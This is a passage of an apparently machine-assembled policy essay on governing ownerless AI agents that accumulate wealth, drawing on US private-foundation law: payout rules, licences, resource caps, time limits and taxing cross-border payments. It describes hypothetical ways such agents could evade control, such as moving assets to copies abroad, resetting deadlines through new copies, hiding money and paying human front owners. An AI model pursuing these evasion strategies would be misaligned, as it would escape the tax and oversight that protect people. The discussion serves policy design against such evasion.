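The 5 per cent that American foundations must spend each year is close to Korinek and Lockwood's first rate, at which an AI pays 4.8 units for every 100 it has at the start of the year. Both rules depend on what an institution owns, so it can't avoid paying by reporting no income. The money supports people even if the institution would rather keep growing. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a nonprofit running an AI for humanity's benefit should choose to pay out the same fraction, 1 − *β*, every year.

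The earlier ban on unreasonable accumulation had worked less well. Troyer recalls in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* that it was difficult and expensive to enforce, and that foundations could avoid it by owning assets that produced no income. The Treasury surveyed 213 large business holdings of foundations in the 1960s, and almost half had paid the foundation nothing in the year surveyed.

The fixed percentage came with graduated penalties. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* explains that a foundation that pays out too little owes a tax of 30 per cent of the shortfall for each year it remains unpaid, and a further 100 per cent if it still hasn't paid out the shortfall 90 days after a notice. A foundation that should have paid out $5 million but paid out $3 million would owe $600,000 for the first year, then another $2 million if it ignored the notice. Troyer reports that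 audits in the 1970s and 1980s consistently found high compliance.

Trammell suggests imposing a similar spending requirement on rich individuals, which he describes as, in effect, a 100 per cent tax on saving above a certain level. For an ownerless agent, lawmakers would also have to decide who received the money. Those people would become its beneficiaries, so an agent that obeyed the rule would no longer be ownerless.

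The U.S. Code leaves out assets that a foundation uses directly in its charitable work, such as a museum building, when calculating the minimum the foundation must pay out. A similar exemption for an AI agent's working computers could cover most of what it owned. Troyer notes that a grant to another foundation doesn't count towards the minimum if the donor controls the recipient, and payments from an agent to its own copies shouldn't count either.

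A tax authority would need to value the agent's assets every year. It could look up the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet on a public blockchain, but it might not know whose wallet it was. It would also need someone to penalise, and an ownerless agent may not have trustees or bank accounts as a foundation does. The authority could instead turn to the companies that host the agent and process its payments, which could withhold the money. An agent with copies abroad could respond by moving assets to one of them before the valuation date, or by overpaying it for a service.

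### Licences and caps

Edward I's officials decided case by case whether a monastery could acquire land. A government could similarly require ownerless agents to get a licence before buying data centres, power stations or land. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* surveys economists' discussions of state-issued permits for computing hardware and robots.

A licence fee can slow growth even if every licence is granted. If agents paid 15 per cent on top of the price of everything they bought, as monasteries later did for land, they would grow at 8.7 per cent a year instead of 10 and take about 700 years to reach parity instead of 250. A 25 per cent fee would cut their growth to 8 per cent and remove their advantage over people who spent a fifth of their income.

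A data centre is easy to find because it needs a building, a grid connection and a lot of electricity. The power company could refuse to connect an unlicensed one. But an inspector can't tell from outside whose software is running on the machines, and an agent could rent computers instead of buying them. Licensing would therefore have to cover rentals too, and cloud companies would have to check their customers.

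The economist Shruti Rajagopalan has proposed much of the necessary system in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The proposal draws on the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and driverless cars. Agents would have to be identifiable and registered with verified details, and money would have to be available to pay for any harm. Records would cover each agent's whole life, and authorities could suspend it. Rajagopalan aims to find a person who can bear responsibility, but the same records could show how much an agent and its copies had bought.

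Some American legislators want to ban AI from owning property. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) describes a Missouri bill that would stop AI from holding title to any property, including land, intellectual property and digital assets. News From The States reports a similar bill in Ohio. Such bans would stop agents from registering land in their own names, but would do little about an agent that controls a cryptocurrency wallet, since it doesn't legally own the money anyway.

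A cap on agents' share of a resource, short of a ban, can protect people without stopping the agents' growth. The Treasury proposed in 1965 that no foundation should own more than 20 per cent of any one business, and Congress included limits on business holdings in the 1969 law. A foundation could still keep growing by owning a fifth of each of a hundred companies. Similarly, if ownerless agents could use no more than a tenth of a country's electricity, people would keep the other nine-tenths however rich the agents became. This would directly address the danger that agents outbid people for energy. The cap would have to cover all the agents together, because an agent could avoid an individual cap by copying itself.

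### Time limits

In 1969 Senator Albert Gore, father of the later vice-president, wanted to limit foundations' lives to 25 years. According to Troyer, the Senate Finance Committee agreed instead to end their tax benefits after 40 years, but the full Senate rejected this by 69 votes to 15. A similar rule for AI agents would let an agent reinvest for a fixed period and then require it to pay out all its capital.

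How well a 40-year limit worked would depend on the return on capital. In the 10 per cent example, the agents would have about 2 per cent of all wealth when they had to pay. If capital earned 100 per cent and people spent a fifth of their income, the agents would have 41 per cent. The limit would have to be much shorter in a fast-growing economy.

It is harder for a court to determine when an agent began than when a person died. Under a 40-year limit, an agent could give everything to a new copy in year 39 and claim another 40 years, or replace its software piece by piece until little of the original remained. To prevent this, the law could attach the deadline to the money, so that any agent receiving capital from another would also inherit the other's deadline. Authorities would need records of these transfers. If one country didn't keep them, an agent could send its money there and bring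 it back with a new deadline.

### Agents with copies in several countries

Moving capital abroad takes less time when returns are high. Trammell considers an investor with equal amounts in two countries who, after one raises taxes, makes all new investments in the other. At a 5 per cent return, it takes more than eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At 100 per cent, it takes less than a year. Robots would also remove the need to invest where skilled workers live, and might eventually operate in international waters or space, outside any country's territory.

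Governments can threaten today's tax havens with sanctions because most havens have small economies. Trammell warns that a country that attracted most of the world's machines could outgrow all the others, which would then be unable to threaten it.

A country can still tax business that foreigners do with its residents. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, modelled a country that pays foreign companies for AI. A levy on those payments could capture some of the foreigners' profits, which a wealth tax on the country's residents couldn't reach. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats gains that go to autonomous AI like gains that go to foreigners, since the country's people lose the money in either case. A levy on payments should therefore work against an ownerless agent wherever it keeps its copies, as long as its customers can't pay it secretly.

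A 5 per cent levy on revenue would take about $1,200 from the freelance agent, which has revenue of $24,100 and a surplus of $6,400. That is 19 per cent of the surplus, close to the fifth of income that people spend in the earlier examples. The levy would take a larger share of the surplus from agents with thinner profit margins, because it is based on revenue.

Governments could also put pressure on business customers, which are easier to find than agents. For example, they could let companies deduct payments to registered agents but not to unregistered ones. For a company taxed at 21 per cent, a $100 job from an unregistered agent would then cost as much after tax as a $127 job from a registered one.

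Registration would have to identify more than a legal owner. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes giving each autonomous system a digital "activity passport" and making the company that benefits liable for any tax. An ownerless agent has no such company, and a shell company could pose as the beneficiary. Copying the rules for ships would also create a problem, since shipowners often register in whichever country has the lightest rules. But ports can detain unsafe foreign ships, and payment companies could likewise refuse agents with inadequate registration.

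### Whether limits would do more harm than good

Limits slow growth that governments could tax later. In Korinek and Lockwood's first example, doubling the tax from 4 to 8 per cent would give people twice as much in the first year but less after about 16 years. A government that collected nothing for ten years and then charged 4 per cent would collect about 50 per cent more each year from then on than one that had charged 4 per cent from the beginning. People with wages and savings could afford to wait. But waiting would give the agents ten more years to become too powerful to tax, as Weinzierl worries they might.

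Korinek and Lockwood themselves oppose taxing computing hardware now, comparing this to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that very high taxes would move AI development abroad without stopping it. These objections apply mainly to taxes on the whole industry. A tax on ownerless agents alone would slow much less investment while such agents were rare, but the government would have to be able to identify them.

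Limits could also encourage agents to hide. An agent facing a 4 per cent annual tax on its capital would be better off hiding if doing so cost it less than that in thefts, unpaid bills and lost customers. Fagan expects untraceable ownership to be attractive for similar reasons. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that legal standing would let agents respond to rewards and punishments. More agents might register and accept the tax if registration let them sue thieves and open bank accounts. The bans proposed in Missouri and Ohio would remove the property rights that make registration worthwhile.

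The main reply is that an agent can hide money much more easily than the computers and electricity it has to buy to grow. Inspectors can visit data centres and power stations, so a rule aimed at those facilities would still work if the government never found the money.

But people can find an asset without finding out who controls it. Cirencester Abbey kept fields it had acquired illegally, even though everyone could see them. An agent could pay a person to be the official owner of its data centre, but it would have to pay them enough that they didn't sell the building and keep the money. Whatever the person spent of those payments would not be reinvested.
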